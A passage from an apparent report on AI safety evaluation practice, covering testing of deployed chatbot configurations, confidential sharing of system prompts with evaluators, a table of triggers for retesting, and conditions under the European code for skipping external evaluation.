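Small organisations can't afford to test many configurations, and the International Network says it is an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. But they don't need a general account of a model's safety. The library can start with a trace of its own chatbot and tests of its most common and most dangerous configurations. If it can't afford that, it can make a narrower claim, such as "we tested the standard website without tools".

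If every company tests its own configuration, nobody can compare the results. This is a good reason to keep a common baseline, but not to test only that. On some benchmarks, differences in settings may also have little effect on scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions, matched those from independent runs, even though testers used different prompts and temperatures. When Epoch AI varied these settings for one open model, the model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions.

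That result is only modestly reassuring for safety tests, because a system prompt can include a direct instruction to refuse more often but can't change the correct answer to a science question.

Companies may not want to publish their system prompts and filters, since attackers could exploit them and competitors copy them. They can instead share them with outside testers in confidence. The European Commission's code provides for giving evaluators the system prompt where appropriate, and independent evaluators who need confidential information must agree to protect it. The developer can then publish the score with a general description of the configuration, such as "standard consumer prompt, web search on, filters on". Companies don't have to reveal their usage shares either, because customers can apply their own weights to a published matrix.

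Confidential testing still requires the public to trust the tester. Tests through the ordinary website provide a partial check, because they include the real prompt and filters even if the tester can't see them.

A company may update its product before a thorough test is finished. This limits how long a result remains valid, but it doesn't make the default configuration a better guide. Frequent updates are a reason to use small tests that a company can repeat automatically, and to record the date and configuration of each result.

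### When to test again

The right response depends on what has changed:

| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| People use already tested configurations in different proportions | Recalculate the weighted score |
| A new judge or scoring program | Re-score saved responses with both versions |
| A new model version, provider, system prompt, scaffold, retriever or filter | Trace the calls again, screen, and confirm the affected configurations |
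| A tool that can do something new, or a new group of users | Start again from the safety claim |
| A serious incident | Test the configuration in which it happened, then similar ones |

Changes in use can affect the weighted score even when the software stays the same. For Opus 4.6, moving 13% of all requests from direct calls to map-reduce would lower the score by 2 points, the smallest difference that Gringras thinks could plausibly affect a deployment decision. A company can monitor such shifts from its usage records without running the model again.

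Even system prompt edits that look minor warrant a new test, because a few sentences can change a score as much as they did for GPT-5.2 in *Mind the GAP*.

Some changes happen without notice, for example when a provider replaces the model behind a general name or serves a compressed copy. To catch these, a company can send the same items through the product every week and compare the responses with earlier ones. A hundred items will reveal only large changes, but a sudden shift in the responses is a good reason to run a proper test.

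Companies should agree on these triggers before a launch, when nobody is yet under pressure to call a change minor. METR (2025) includes this idea in a sample safety framework, based partly on the European code, that specifies when to run lighter and fuller evaluations during development and use.

Unchanged benchmark scores are not enough to justify skipping a test. Under the European Commission's code, a developer can skip independent external evaluation of a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no change in its abilities, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. A library that gives its chatbot the power to suspend accounts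 would fail the last condition, even if every benchmark score stayed the same.
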